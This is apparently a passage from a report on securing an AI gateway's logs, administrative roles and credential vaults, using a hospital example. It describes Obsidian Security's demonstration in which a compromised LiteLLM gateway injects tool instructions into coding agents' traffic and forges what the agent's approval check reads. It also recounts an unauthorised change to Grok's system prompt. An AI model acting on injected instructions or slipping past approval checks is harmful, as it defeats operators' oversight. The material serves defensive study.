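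Fluent Bit's *Scope* (2025) lists no reported exploitation of any of the flaws. Many of the flaws require network access to the collector, which a careful organisation would restrict. Fluent Bit classes four of the problems reported to it as security issues and a fifth as an ordinary decoding bug, whereas the CERT Coordination Center counts five vulnerabilities. Fluent Bit names 4.0.13 and 4.1.1 as the repaired versions, and CERT names 4.2.0, so 4.2.0 or later satisfies both.

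### Records that are false from the start

A gateway can also write a false record as an event happens. In Obsidian Security's 2026 demonstration on LiteLLM, a compromised gateway inserted tool instructions into coding agents' traffic. It did this through callbacks, an ordinary feature that runs added code as requests and responses pass through. LiteLLM uses callbacks for tasks such as sending logs to outside services, but they can also change the traffic. Obsidian Security found that callbacks loaded from the gateway's configuration file never appear in its administration pages, so an administrator could check every page of the console and see nothing wrong.

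The researchers also got past a separate safety check that the coding agent asked to approve each action. The check's traffic went through the same compromised gateway, so the added code could change what the check read and make a forged action look permissible. The code then removed signs of the forgery from the next request to the model provider.

The researchers first had to take over the server, which they did through flaws that LiteLLM had fully repaired by 25 April 2026. But callbacks are a legitimate feature, so anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration and add code to its server can still install one without exploiting a flaw. Obsidian Security recommends checking the configuration file and the installed code directly, because the console may not show an added callback.

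Any gateway that both enforces a rule and records that it did so could produce a false record. When a ward application requests a discharge letter, for example, a hospital's gateway might remove the patient's name, forward the rest to the AI provider and log that the filter ran. Someone who controls the gateway can make it skip the filter and write the same log entry. The application still receives a letter, and the provider can't tell that the name should have been removed. No other system in the hospital handles both the original request and the forwarded one, so none can compare them and find that the name was left in.

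If the gateway still supplies the log's contents, it can record false entries even when the log is stored elsewhere. Cryptographic methods can reveal later changes to an entry, but not whether it was true when written. To detect a false entry, an investigator would need to compare what the application sent with what the provider received. Both must have kept the text, and providers may keep it only briefly.

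The gateway should still keep its own records. An outside observer can see that a name disappeared from a request but may not know which rule removed it, which version of the policy applied or which administrator had set it. A gateway that records accurately is the best source for those facts. The hospital also needs a second record of the traffic, from a system that the gateway's administrators do not control, so that it can check whether the gateway's entries are true.

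### Records removed by settings

The easiest way to remove records is to use the console's own settings, such as the retention period for request logs. A scheduled job deletes records older than that period, but limits on each run may save part of the log. According to LiteLLM, one run by default deletes at most 500,000 rows from each table and stops after five minutes. If the hospital handles 5,000 requests a day, a year of records comes to about 1.8 million rows. If an administrator cut the retention period to seven days, the job would need at least four runs to delete everything older. If it ran once a day, a colleague who noticed on the second morning could still save many of the records. A smaller hospital with 300,000 rows could lose everything older than a week in a single run.

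Administrators can also stop LiteLLM from writing any request records to its database. LiteLLM's *Team/Key Based Logging* explains that a team's own administrator, who has narrower powers, can disconnect an outside service that receives the team's logs, but only a top-level administrator can use the command that disables the team's logging outright. If the hospital made a ward manager the administrator of the ward's team, that manager could stop the ward's records from being copied to the outside service.

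Until LiteLLM (2026) fixed CVE-2026-35029, a missing administrator check, anyone with a valid login could change the gateway's running configuration, possibly including its logging settings.

Commercial terms, like settings, can leave an organisation without some logs. In 2023, Chinese hackers broke into email accounts at US organisations and government agencies, and critics faulted Microsoft for offering some of the relevant logs only to premium customers. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft later gave government agencies access to the logs regardless of licence and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days. Before that, an organisation without a premium licence could have kept all of Microsoft's default settings and still lacked the records it needed.

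Sometimes an organisation has to weaken its log to protect itself. This happened with CVE-2026-42208, the flaw in LiteLLM's key check that Clark saw an attacker use. OSV's *LiteLLM has SQL Injection in Proxy API key verification* (2026) advises anyone who cannot upgrade immediately to disable error logs. Outsiders reached the faulty database query through the gateway's error handling, and disabling the logs closes that route.

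With the stopgap in place, the gateway's database no longer receives records of failed requests, though the ordinary request log keeps running. According to an older copy of LiteLLM's documentation, the missing records include the details of each error. Failed requests are often the first sign of an attack, so the stopgap made organisations safer but less able to see who was trying to get in. This is reasonable for a few hours or days, provided that somebody writes down when the error log was switched off and switches it back on after upgrading to version 1.83.7 or later. Otherwise, an investigator might later mistake the absence of errors for a quiet period.

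The flaw also threatened existing records. OSV warns that an attacker might have been able to change the database as well as read it, and LiteLLM stores its audit log there. A developer's note, yuneng-jiang (2026), in *[Feature] Add Audit Log Export to External Callbacks*, shows that until March 2026 the gateway had no way to export that log. When the flaw became public in April, many organisations probably still had only the copy in the exposed database. LiteLLM sensibly advised users whose gateways had been reachable from untrusted networks to examine the database's own query history, which the database keeps separately from the gateway's log.

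### Which failures are well documented?

The evidence for gaps and faults is strong. Microsoft acknowledged its 2024 loss and accepted both Copilot reports as "important" flaws, and PayPal's engineers described the leaking queue in their own system. Companies rarely have a motive to invent faults in their own products. LiteLLM's documentation explains how to use its settings, so they are also easy to verify.

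There is less evidence of deliberate alteration through an AI console than of faults. Obsidian Security showed that it can work, and the flaws in Fluent Bit and LiteLLM would have given attackers further opportunities, but a demonstration cannot establish how often it happens. Incident reports cannot settle the question either, because successful forgeries go unrecognised, while faults that affect thousands of customers are hard to hide. An investigator who finds a gap should therefore consider a fault first, but should not rule out that an administrator created the gap expecting it to be blamed on one.

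| Failure | Documented case and cause | Who can cause it | Could a later reader notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never written | Copilot and Copilot Studio: flaws | The supplier's developers, by mistake; users who know of the gap can exploit it | Rarely from the log alone; a test or a second record of the event can reveal it |
| Lost in collection | Microsoft in 2024 and WatchGuard in 2026: faults | Engineers who run or update the collector; an intruder on its server | Sometimes, from a drop in volume or a supplier's notice |
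| Changed in processing | LiteLLM's redaction and filters: settings. Fluent Bit: flaws, with no reported exploitation | Whoever configures the pipeline; callers, where the gateway lets them; outsiders who can reach a vulnerable collector | Usually for redaction; for a forged or misdirected record, only by comparison with the source |
| False from the start | Obsidian Security's demonstration: simulated malice | Anyone who controls the gateway's server or its code | Not from the gateway's log; only by comparison with the application's and provider's records |
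| Removed by settings | LiteLLM's retention controls and error-log stopgap: settings | Console administrators; team administrators, for some outside copies | Often, from a sudden cut-off or a missing type of record; the reason may remain unknown |

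## How should administrative power be divided?

Any of the hospital's four administrators can switch off the patient-name filter and then change what the log keeps. Separation of duties would split these powers between two accounts, so an administrator would need an accomplice, a careless colleague or a second account to do both. The separation fails when one person holds both accounts, when both accounts depend on the same login system, or when the software doesn't check who is making a request.

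### Where the rule comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder named the rule "separation of privilege" in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), though banks and armies had used it before computer scientists did. They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than one that needs only one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations. After that, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose what the lock protects. They credit the point to the computer scientist Roger Needham and compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box.

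David Clark and David Wilson applied separation of duty to business computing in 1987. Their example, as retold by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, is a purchase in four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. A company that cannot spare four people could instead require at least three for the whole purchase and never let the person who ordered the goods authorise the payment.

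Clark and Wilson also explained why software can't do this job alone. A computer can check that its records agree, but it can't confirm that the goods are in the warehouse. Similarly, the hospital's console can check that a policy change is in the right format, but only a person can judge whether the wards need it.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation, an organisation decides in advance who holds which permissions and never gives one person all of them. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold all the permissions, but the software keeps a history of each task and stops anyone from doing two conflicting steps in the same task. For example, someone who orders a shipment can't pay for it but can pay for a colleague's. Nash and Poland gave an early example of a dynamic policy from commercial practice and showed that software could enforce it efficiently.

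Dynamic separation suits a small team, because two administrators can check each other's work. But it depends on an accurate history, so the people it restrains must not be able to edit that history. Static separation is therefore better for control of the log.

Static separation also has a loophole. Li and colleagues imagine a worker, Bob, who orders goods, then loses permission to order and gains permission to pay. Bob never holds both permissions at once, yet he can pay for his own order. Before a hospital administrator moves from writing policies to approving them, the hospital should cancel that person's open requests.

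Some products offer a weaker rule that only stops a person from using two conflicting roles in the same login session. Li and colleagues point out that the person can log out, log in under the other role and finish the task. Confusingly, the main US standard for role-based access control calls this rule "dynamic separation of duty". A buyer who sees that phrase should ask whether the software tracks who did the earlier steps.

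### A formal test

Li and colleagues define static separation exactly. Let T be the set of permissions that a task needs, and let P(u) be the permissions that person u holds. The organisation chooses k, the smallest number of people who should be able to complete the task together. The system is safe if, for every group of k − 1 people,

P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ … ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ T

A system passes the test for a given k if no group of fewer than k people holds all the permissions an action requires. At the hospital, switching off the filter without leaving a trace requires one permission to change filters and another to change log settings. Every administrator has both and could do it alone, so the hospital fails the test even for k = 2.

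For k = 2, a computer only has to check each person's permissions in turn. For larger values it has to check groups of people, and the number of groups grows quickly. Li and colleagues mention a European bank with about 40,000 users, which would have about 800 million pairs to check with k = 3 and more than 10 trillion groups of three with k = 4. Li and colleagues also prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. For a hospital with a handful of administrators and a k of two or three, the check is trivial.

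Their other result affects more organisations, since most declare certain roles mutually exclusive and check that nobody holds conflicting roles, rather than checking people's combined permissions. That check is quick, but verifying that the exclusions prevent any one person from getting the full set of permissions is coNP-complete, even when each rule covers just two roles. Li and colleagues show how to translate the problem into a standard logic problem that existing programs usually solve well. The organisation has to repeat this verification whenever a role gains a permission, but not each time an employee joins.

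Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) found the same difficulty in a newer model called next-generation access control. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every combination, but it performed close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes.

The hospital could check six roles by hand, as long as someone repeats the check after each software update. But a list of exclusions doesn't help if one role contains every permission, as LiteLLM's top role does.

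The formal test also covers only the permissions people hold now, and some people can give themselves more. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file means checking whether O'Hara can change the list of permitted readers, then whether O'Hara can change who may edit that list, and so on. The power to assign roles is therefore at least as sensitive as the power to change a filter.

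### Six roles for the hospital

The hospital could replace its single top role with six narrower ones.

| Role | What the person can do | Must not also be | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Keep the gateway running, issue keys within set limits, block a misbehaving application | Log custodian | Operators can reach the server and could hide their own mistakes |
| Policy author | Draft changes to models, system prompts, filters and log settings | Approver | Authors could approve their own drafts |
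| Approver | Accept or reject a draft, but not edit it | Policy author, identity administrator | An approver who controls accounts could create a second person on paper |
| Identity administrator | Create accounts and assign roles | Policy author, approver, log custodian | This person could assemble a full set of permissions |
| Log custodian | Manage the log store, its retention period and access to it | Any role that changes the console or its accounts | The log records what those people do |
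| Auditor | Read settings and logs, but change nothing | Any other role | Auditors would be reviewing their own work |

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* supports the strictest lines in this table. It advises that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. It also recommends giving only some privileged users control of logging, since people subject to an audit could otherwise stop the logging or alter the records.

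The hospital could fill the six roles with existing staff. The same person can be operator and policy author, so two of the four console administrators could do both jobs while the other two act as approvers. A central IT department usually manages staff accounts already. The security team could look after the log, and the data protection officer could read it.

When the author of a change, its approver and the log custodian are different people, switching off a filter takes the author and the approver, and removing the evidence as well takes all three. But an identity administrator alone could create accounts for all three roles, so role changes need approval too. Even then, the identity administrator and one dishonest approver could create the remaining accounts. Switching off the filter and removing the evidence requires three people only if the log store has separate accounts that the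 identity administrator can't change.

A gateway may not offer these six roles. On LiteLLM, the hospital would have to build part of the division outside the product, for example by keeping settings in a file that two people must review. A more serious limit, according to Obsidian Security, is that even in current releases someone with LiteLLM's top role can make the gateway start programs on its own server. The company calls this a trade-off and advises treating the role as equivalent to control of the machine. Nobody at the hospital should use the role for daily work, and it would be better assigned to an emergency account.

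### How two-person approval works

Two-person approval holds a change until a second authorised person, not the requester, approves it. Microsoft Intune, the device-management console that attackers reportedly misused at Stryker, has a version of it. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes a process that a governance console could copy with a few additions:

1. An administrator edits a protected setting in the usual way and writes a justification. Intune holds the change back.
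2. An approver opens the request and sees who submitted it, when, what type of operation it is and why the requester wants it. At the hospital, the approver should also see the old and new settings side by side, because "routine maintenance" could describe almost anything.
3. The approver accepts or rejects the request and can add a note. Nobody can approve their own request, and this applies to Global Administrators too.
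4. A request that nobody takes further within three days expires. The requester then has to submit it again, which prevents someone from using a forgotten request months later.
5. After approval, the original requester selects "Complete" and Intune makes the change. A console should apply exactly the version that the approver saw and ask for a new approval if anyone has edited it.
6. Intune's audit log records the request and the approval. Each change of status stays visible on the request pages for up to 30 days, so an investigator who comes later needs the audit log.

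Microsoft warns that if an organisation chooses the wrong type of group for its approvers during setup, Intune doesn't recognise the members and gives no error message. An organisation can also lock itself out if it requires approval for role changes before giving the approvers their own roles, because it may then need an approval that nobody can give. Microsoft says to fix this by deleting the rule that protects roles. The hospital should therefore require two people to delete an approval rule, which Intune supports. Otherwise, one administrator could remove the protection and then make the change.

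Scripts can also bypass the check. Recast Software describes how Microsoft extended Intune's approvals to scripts and automation programs, whose changes to protected settings now fail unless they go through the approval process. An organisation can exempt particular programs so that they keep working, but anyone who controls an exempt program can then make changes without a second person. The hospital should therefore keep the list of exemptions short and require two people to add to it.

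### Which changes need two people?

After the attack on Stryker, CISA recommended requiring a second person's approval for device wipes and for changes to applications, scripts, administrator roles and configurations. It also recommended phishing-resistant logins and roles limited to particular actions and devices. CISA wrote this advice for tools that manage computers and phones, but it is reasonable to extend it to AI consoles.

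The hospital should start with log settings, requiring two people to approve any change that turns logging off, narrows what the log records, shortens retention, redirects the log or exempts an application from it. If someone switches the discharge letters to a worse model, an intact log shows who did it and when, so the hospital can identify the affected letters. Turning off the log would also deprive the hospital of evidence of that person's later changes. NIST describes two-person control over moving or deleting audit records, and suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

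The next group is changes that weaken protection or move data: removing a filter, changing the model or system prompt behind patient documents, replacing a provider key, adding code to the gateway, assigning a powerful role, and changing the approval rules.

Most other work can stay with one person. An operator who issues an ordinary virtual key with a small budget can't do much damage, and approvers who had to review many trivial requests would learn to approve without reading. One person should also be able to make the system stricter, for example by blocking an agent or suspending a model, because a mistake would interrupt a service but wouldn't expose records. The same person would need a second signature to lift the restriction.

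### How much safer are two accounts?

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance each year of taking over any particular administrator's account. If a change needs two particular accounts, and the two thefts are independent, the attacker's chance of getting both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%, which is 50 times lower than if the change needed only one.

However, the hospital's administrators probably all log in through one identity system, which creates accounts and resets passwords. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that an attacker takes over that system and, with it, every account. The total risk is then 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0004, or about 0.54%, and the shared system accounts for more than 90% of it.

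The hospital has four administrators, and an attacker can pick the easiest target. The table shows the risk for one or two named accounts and for any of the four.

| Accounts the attacker needs | Risk if accounts are independent | Risk with a 0.5% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One particular account | 2.00% | 2.49% |
| Two particular accounts | 0.04% | 0.54% |
| Any one of four | 7.76% | 8.22% |
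| Any two of four | 0.23% | 0.73% |

The hospital is now in the third row. If it let any administrator approve any other's request, it would move to the last row and cut its risk by a factor of about 11. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the gain in the first calculation.

Further gains have to come mainly from the shared system. A third approver would lower the risk for named accounts only from 0.54% to 0.50%, and login protection that halved the risk to each account would lower it only to 0.51%. Saltzer and Schroeder advised in 1975 that designers minimise the machinery that every user shares and depends on. The hospital could give approvers a physical security key that the console checks directly, so that an attacker who controlled the identity system still couldn't approve a change. The hospital would then need a way to replace lost keys that doesn't depend on the identity system.

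These percentages are illustrations, and they describe theft. They say little about two colleagues who decide to cooperate.

### When the software skips a check

Even if an organisation divides its roles well, its software may not enforce them. Several products failed to enforce roles in 2026.

Accounts with LiteLLM's read-only role, the obvious choice for the hospital's auditor, could change the gateway's settings because an administrator check was missing (CVE-2026-35029). In a laboratory test, Zenity Labs used a read-only account to take over the administrator's login and lock the administrator out. LiteLLM now requires the top role for such changes. The official fix came in version 1.83.0, although Zenity Labs found that version 1.81.0 already blocked the attempt.

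Obsidian Security found two more missing checks. When users created keys for themselves, LiteLLM checked that the key belonged to the user but not that the user was entitled to the key's permissions. Developers had intended the list of permissions to restrict a key, but it could also give the key more access than its owner's role allowed. NVD's *CVE-2026-47101* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies this as incorrect authorization.

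The second flaw let users promote themselves. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47102* (2026), LiteLLM let people edit only their own account but did not limit which details they could change, so they could change their own role. An administrator of a single organisation within the gateway could use this flaw directly, but an ordinary user had to use the first flaw beforehand.

Obsidian Security reported both flaws in February. The first check was missing from every function that wrote keys, and LiteLLM needed three code changes to fix this. NVD lists version 1.83.10 as fixing the self-promotion flaw, but only 1.83.14 contains all the fixes. Obsidian Security traces the problem to each layer relying on an earlier one to have checked the caller. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of "complete mediation" rules this out by requiring a check on every access to every object.

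Paperclip, an open-source control plane for AI agents, let users approve their own requests for credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports research by Oasis Security, published in August. Anyone could register without confirming an email address, request a credential and approve the request themselves, which gave them a lasting key with wide powers (CVE-2026-41679). Paperclip also let only its top administrators create a new company in the system, but it applied a weaker check to importing one, which had much the same effect. Version 2026.416.0 requires top-level rights for these imports. The hospital should therefore test each route to a protected change, including imports, scripts and direct calls to the gateway.

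A review process can also fail to stop a change. On 14 May 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, and Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said that someone had "circumvented" its existing code review for prompts. The company promised additional checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts for outsiders to review.

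The statement doesn't explain how the change got past the review. Someone may have had direct access to the live prompt, or may have persuaded a colleague to approve the change, and these problems need different remedies. The account also comes only from xAI, which had an interest in blaming an individual. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the same statement without independent confirmation. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. If both explanations are correct, a single person could still change the prompt three months after the first incident.

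Publishing the prompt also helps, because outsiders can compare it with Grok's behaviour, though they can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. A hospital could similarly show ward managers the prompt used for their discharge letters and tell them each time it changes.

### Small teams, delay and habit

A clinic with one IT employee can't separate six roles, but it can give control of the log to someone else, such as an outside IT provider or the practice manager, and have the console notify that person of every settings change. This detects misuse but doesn't prevent it, so it is weaker than requiring approval, though far better than letting one person control both the settings and the log. A clinic with two administrators can use dynamic separation for policy changes and give the log to a third person outside the team.

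In a hospital, delay is a more serious objection to two-person approval. Suppose the patient-name filter starts to remove "Addison" from "Addison's disease" at two in the morning, and discharge letters go out without the diagnosis. The administrator on duty has a good reason to switch the filter off. Intune would not notify an approver of the request, and Microsoft advises people with urgent requests to contact an approver directly. NIST says organisations should not require two-person approval when public safety depends on an immediate response.

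The hospital can avoid most of this conflict by planning for it. The administrator could suspend the letter-drafting service without approval, since doing so makes the system stricter, and doctors could write letters by hand until an approver answers the phone. If the hospital can't do without the service, it needs an approver on call every night or an emergency account.

Approvers can also get into the habit of saying yes. The earlier calculation then no longer holds, because an attacker with one stolen account may not need another. Suppose the approver accepts one in ten harmful requests. The chance of a successful attack through a particular author's account is then 0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 0.24%, six times the figure for two independent thefts, before counting any shared failure. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people apply protections correctly only when the protections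 are easy to use. For approvals, that means few requests, a clear display of what will change, and approvers who understand it. The auditor could also pick some approved changes each month and ask the approver to explain them.

The last objection is that the rule is about people, but software compares accounts. Intune requires two administrator accounts, and one person could hold both. Administrators often have a second account for good reasons. NIST, for example, recommends that they use an account without special powers for everyday work. This is a problem when both accounts can request or approve changes, or when an AI agent approves changes under an account that the requester controls. The formal test also gives a false result if it counts each account as a separate person. The hospital should link every account to a named employee in its staff records, combine the permissions of each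 employee's accounts, and then check whether one person can complete a sensitive task alone.

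## What does a credential vault protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Dividing roles among the hospital's staff does not protect the secrets that the console uses. The gateway needs three provider keys, a database password and a way to write to the log, even at night, when nobody is there to enter credentials. A vault is a service that stores such credentials, issues them on request according to set rules, and keeps a record of doing so. It can keep keys out of configuration files, backups and laptops, and can make some stolen credentials expire within minutes. It gives much less protection against an intruder who controls the console, because the intruder can use the console to request credentials from the vault.

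### How a vault issues a credential

Suppose the hospital uses HashiCorp Vault, a common product, and the console needs to reach its database. HashiCorp's *Dynamic secrets management* describes a process that would work like this:

1. The console proves its identity, for example with a signed statement from the cloud platform it runs on.
2. The vault looks up the rule for that identity. The hospital's rule might allow access to the console's own database but not to the payroll database.
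3. The vault logs in to the database with a powerful account of its own, creates a temporary account there and gives the console the password.
4. The vault attaches a lease, which sets how long the password will work, and records the request and the response in its own audit log.
5. The console can renew the lease if the rule allows it. When the lease runs out, the vault deletes the temporary account.

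An administrator can also end a lease early. According to HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke*, a single command can cancel every credential that Vault has issued for one system, which is useful after a break-in.

Storing a provider key in a vault often doesn't make it expire any sooner. LiteLLM reads provider keys from Vault's key-value store, which stores them as entered and doesn't issue leases to limit how long they work. The hospital gains a central place to replace the key and a record of each time someone reads it from the vault, but a thief with a copy can use the key until somebody cancels it at the provider. For OpenAI, HashiCorp offers a plugin that issues expiring keys.

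Anthropic has removed the need for a stored key. An application presents a signed token from its organisation's own identity system, and Anthropic checks it against a rule and returns an access token. The access token lasts between one minute and 24 hours, with a default of one hour (Anthropic, *Workload Identity Federation*). Anthropic made this method generally available in June 2026, and old keys still work alongside it (Anthropic, *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*, 2026).

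That overlap makes migration easier but can hide a mistake. If an old key remains in an application's environment settings, Anthropic's client software uses it instead of the federation settings stored in the same place. The hospital could set up the new method and not notice that the gateway was still using the permanent key, because discharge letters would keep arriving as usual. The hospital isn't protected until someone deletes that key at Anthropic.

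### The first credential

The console needs a credential before it can request others from the vault. HashiCorp's *Authentication for applications* calls this the "secret zero" problem and describes two solutions. A cloud platform gives each machine a signed identity, which the vault checks with the platform, so nobody has to store a password. In a hospital's own server room, where this may not be available, a deployment tool that the vault already trusts can put a login on each new machine.

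The deployment tool then becomes a target, because anyone who controls it may be able to reach the secrets of every application it installs. HashiCorp recommends splitting the login into two parts and delivering them by different routes, so that no single tool handles both. The secret part can be sent in a wrapper that can be opened only once and only within a set time, such as 60 seconds. If a thief opens it first, the console's attempt to open it fails, and the hospital can treat that failure as an alarm.

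LiteLLM's *Hashicorp Vault* gives a much looser example than HashiCorp's. It puts the gateway's vault login in environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. In HashiCorp's example, the secret part of the login can be used only once, within 15 minutes, and the token the application then receives lasts an hour. LiteLLM's example doesn't limit the number of uses, and its token lasts 32 days. It also lets the gateway read, change and delete everything in the key-value store. The gateway needs some of these permissions if it keeps virtual keys there, but if other hospital applications shared the store, an intruder on the gateway could delete their secrets too.

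Stricter settings can make the gateway less reliable. With one-use logins, the deployment tool has to deliver a new login each time the gateway logs in, so a restart could fail if the tool is down.

### How long does a stolen credential work?

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime, it will keep working for half that lifetime on average. A key that the hospital replaces every 90 days would work for another 45 days on average, and a 15-minute credential for another 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times shorter.

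Many real settings fall between the two. HashiCorp, for example, suggests starting with leases of 24 to 48 hours and adjusting them to the application.

| Credential | Lifetime | Average time it works after theft |
|---|---|---|
| Provider key on a 90-day rotation | 90 days | 45 days |
| Vault token in LiteLLM's example | 32 days | 16 days |
| HashiCorp's suggested starting point | 24–48 hours | 12–24 hours |
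| Anthropic's default access token | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Short-lived credential | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

Anthropic's client software normally replaces a token two minutes before it expires, so the token in use has at least two minutes left. For a 15-minute token, this raises the average time left to 8.5 minutes.

Short credential lifetimes help most when a thief finds a credential in an old backup or log file, or collects thousands and sorts through them later. They help less against an automated attack, which can copy a lot of text in seven minutes.

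The calculation also assumes that the thief can't get another credential. HashiCorp promises that short-lived credentials leave attackers with "a tiny window", but an intruder who still controls the console can request a new one whenever the last expires. Ten days of access would take 960 credentials of 15 minutes each, and the requests for them could look just like the console's normal ones.

If an intruder controls the console for a time C, their access lasts for C plus at most one credential lifetime L. When C is ten days, cutting L from 15 minutes to one minute shortens the total by about 0.1%, while finding the intruder a day earlier shortens it by about 10%. Short lifetimes are useful once the hospital has removed the intruder, because any credential the intruder copied soon stops working, whereas a permanent key would keep working until somebody cancelled it.

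Replacing a permanent key can be slow because LiteLLM, by default, refreshes its copies of Vault secrets only once every 24 hours. If the hospital puts a new provider key in the vault, the gateway may keep using the old one for up to a day. Cancelling the old key at the provider stops the thief immediately, but it could also stop the discharge letters until the gateway picks up the new key. Staff should therefore rehearse the replacement.

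### What an intruder on the console can still reach

In the LiteLLM intrusion that Microsoft investigated, the intruder found the gateway's keys in its environment variables. Microsoft recommends keeping keys in a secret store instead and replacing any credentials that an exposed gateway held. But if a gateway follows LiteLLM's example, its environment variables would contain the vault login, which an intruder could use to fetch the provider keys. With a platform identity, the gateway doesn't need to store a login, but an intruder who can run programs as the gateway can usually obtain the same identity.

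A program has to hold a key in memory to send it to a provider. According to OpenClaw's *Vault SecretRefs*, the AI agent gateway OpenClaw fetches keys from Vault when it starts and keeps them in memory, without writing them to its configuration file. This protects the file and its backups but not the memory of the running program. Wiz saw intruders extract the master key of another program, LiteLLM, from its memory.

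An intruder who controls the hospital's console may not need to see a provider key to use it. The intruder can make the console send prompts to the providers, and the vault will supply the credentials because the console is entitled to them. A vault checks the requester's identity and permissions, but it can't determine whether a provider key will be used for a discharge letter or for somebody else's work. Narrow rules keep such an intruder away from the payroll database, and spending limits at the providers cap the bill.

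The hospital could also keep the provider keys off the console by having a small separate service add them to the console's outgoing requests. An intruder on the console could then misuse the keys while there but couldn't copy them. HashiCorp takes a similar approach in a design for AI agents, where a separate tool server obtains the credentials and carries out only permitted operations, so the agent never receives the credentials.

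### Temporary powers and emergency accounts

Administrators can also receive their powers for a limited time, through temporary elevation. An administrator works with an ordinary account, requests a stronger role when a task requires it, and loses that role automatically after an hour or two. The hospital's four administrators now hold the top role around the clock, a combined 672 hours a week. If each needed it for two hours a week, the total would be eight hours, or about 1.2% of that.

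Someone who hijacked an administrator's session at a random moment would then rarely find the powers switched on. But a thief who can log in as the administrator can also request elevation, as an intruder on the console can request another credential. The hospital should require a colleague's approval or a fresh check with a physical security key before granting it. Even a short elevation can be dangerous, since the reported wiping of nearly 80,000 devices at Stryker took three hours.

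Session recording keeps a video or a list of commands while an administrator holds these powers. If someone switched off the patient-name filter at 02:10, the recording could show the change and which account made it, even if the console wrote a false log entry, because a separate system makes the recording. It wouldn't prevent the change, and it would miss a script that called the gateway directly. To capture every console session, the console would have to accept administrative connections only through the recorder. Recordings can contain patients' names and passwords, so few people should be able to watch them. The administrators who appear in them shouldn't be able to delete them.

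All these controls can fail, so an emergency account provides wide powers for use only when normal access doesn't work. It is kept sealed and closely watched. It must not depend on the vault or the staff login system, because an outage in either may be the reason someone needs it. The hospital could keep a physical security key for the account in a safe that the administrator on duty and the night site manager must open together. Any login should alert the security team, who would then review what happened and reseal the account with a new credential. Regular tests would confirm that the account and the alert work.

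LiteLLM's master key is a poor choice for this purpose. The running gateway also holds a copy, so locking a printed one in a safe doesn't secure the key. A separate account is easier to monitor, though the hospital still has to protect the master key.

The hospital also needs emergency accounts on the systems that Vault manages. HashiCorp recommends having Vault change the password of its powerful account on each system right after setup. Nobody can retrieve the new password, so staff can't use the account outside Vault. But if the hospital lost Vault and had no other administrator account on the database, it could be locked out.

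### Separate credentials for the log

The console must be able to write to its log, so an intruder on the console can write there too. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the console a credential that only allows it to add entries. The intruder could then add false entries but couldn't remove existing ones, such as the entry for 02:10.

| Credential | Who holds it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
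| Writing | The console | Add entries |
| Reading | The auditor and investigators | Search and read entries |
| Retention | The log custodian, with a second person's approval | Change the retention period and delete expired entries |

Permission to read the log is separate because entries may contain patient data and an intruder who could read them would learn what investigators already knew. Permission to delete entries and permission to change how long they are kept are also separate, because either can be used to destroy evidence. In a database, the writing credential should be able to insert rows but not change or delete them. File stores need more care, since permission to write a file often includes permission to replace an existing one with the same name.

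An append-only credential can't force the console to record an event or describe it accurately. If the log has a size limit, like LiteLLM's optional one for request logs, someone with permission only to add entries could also push out old ones by writing many new ones. An audit log should therefore delete entries by age, and the store should raise an alarm when it starts to fill up.

Choosing where a log goes and how it is written also needs its own permission. A flaw in HashiCorp Vault let users with that permission take control of the server.

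### Flaws in the vaults themselves

In August 2025, the security company Cyata published 14 flaws in two vault products, nine in HashiCorp Vault and five in CyberArk's Conjur, whose commercial version is now called Secrets Manager, Self-Hosted. In Cyata's own list, only six of the flaws score at least 7.0 out of 10, the usual threshold for high severity, although Cyata describes all 14 as high-severity. Three of those six score 9.1, which counts as critical, and one of the other eight scores 3.7.

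One of those three, CVE-2025-6000, let an operator use Vault's audit logging to run code on Vault's server. The operator could choose where to store the log, and Vault didn't check that the location was outside the folder from which it loads add-on programs. According to HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2025-14* (2025), the operator needed permission to configure audit logs at the top level of a Vault installation that had an add-on folder. The flaw affected the free edition from version 0.8.0 to 1.20.0, and HashiCorp fixed it in 1.20.1. Vault now refuses to write logs to the add-on folder and by default no longer lets operators add their own text to the start of each log line.

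Cyata says the flaw had existed for nine years and was the first publicly reported way to run code on a Vault server remotely. Other flaws weakened Vault's limits on password guessing and its second login step. Another let an administrator gain Vault's top role, because the check meant to prevent this read role names differently from the code that later applied them. Cyata combined several of these flaws into routes from the login page to control of the server, but the routes required particular settings, an administrator's account or a stolen private key.

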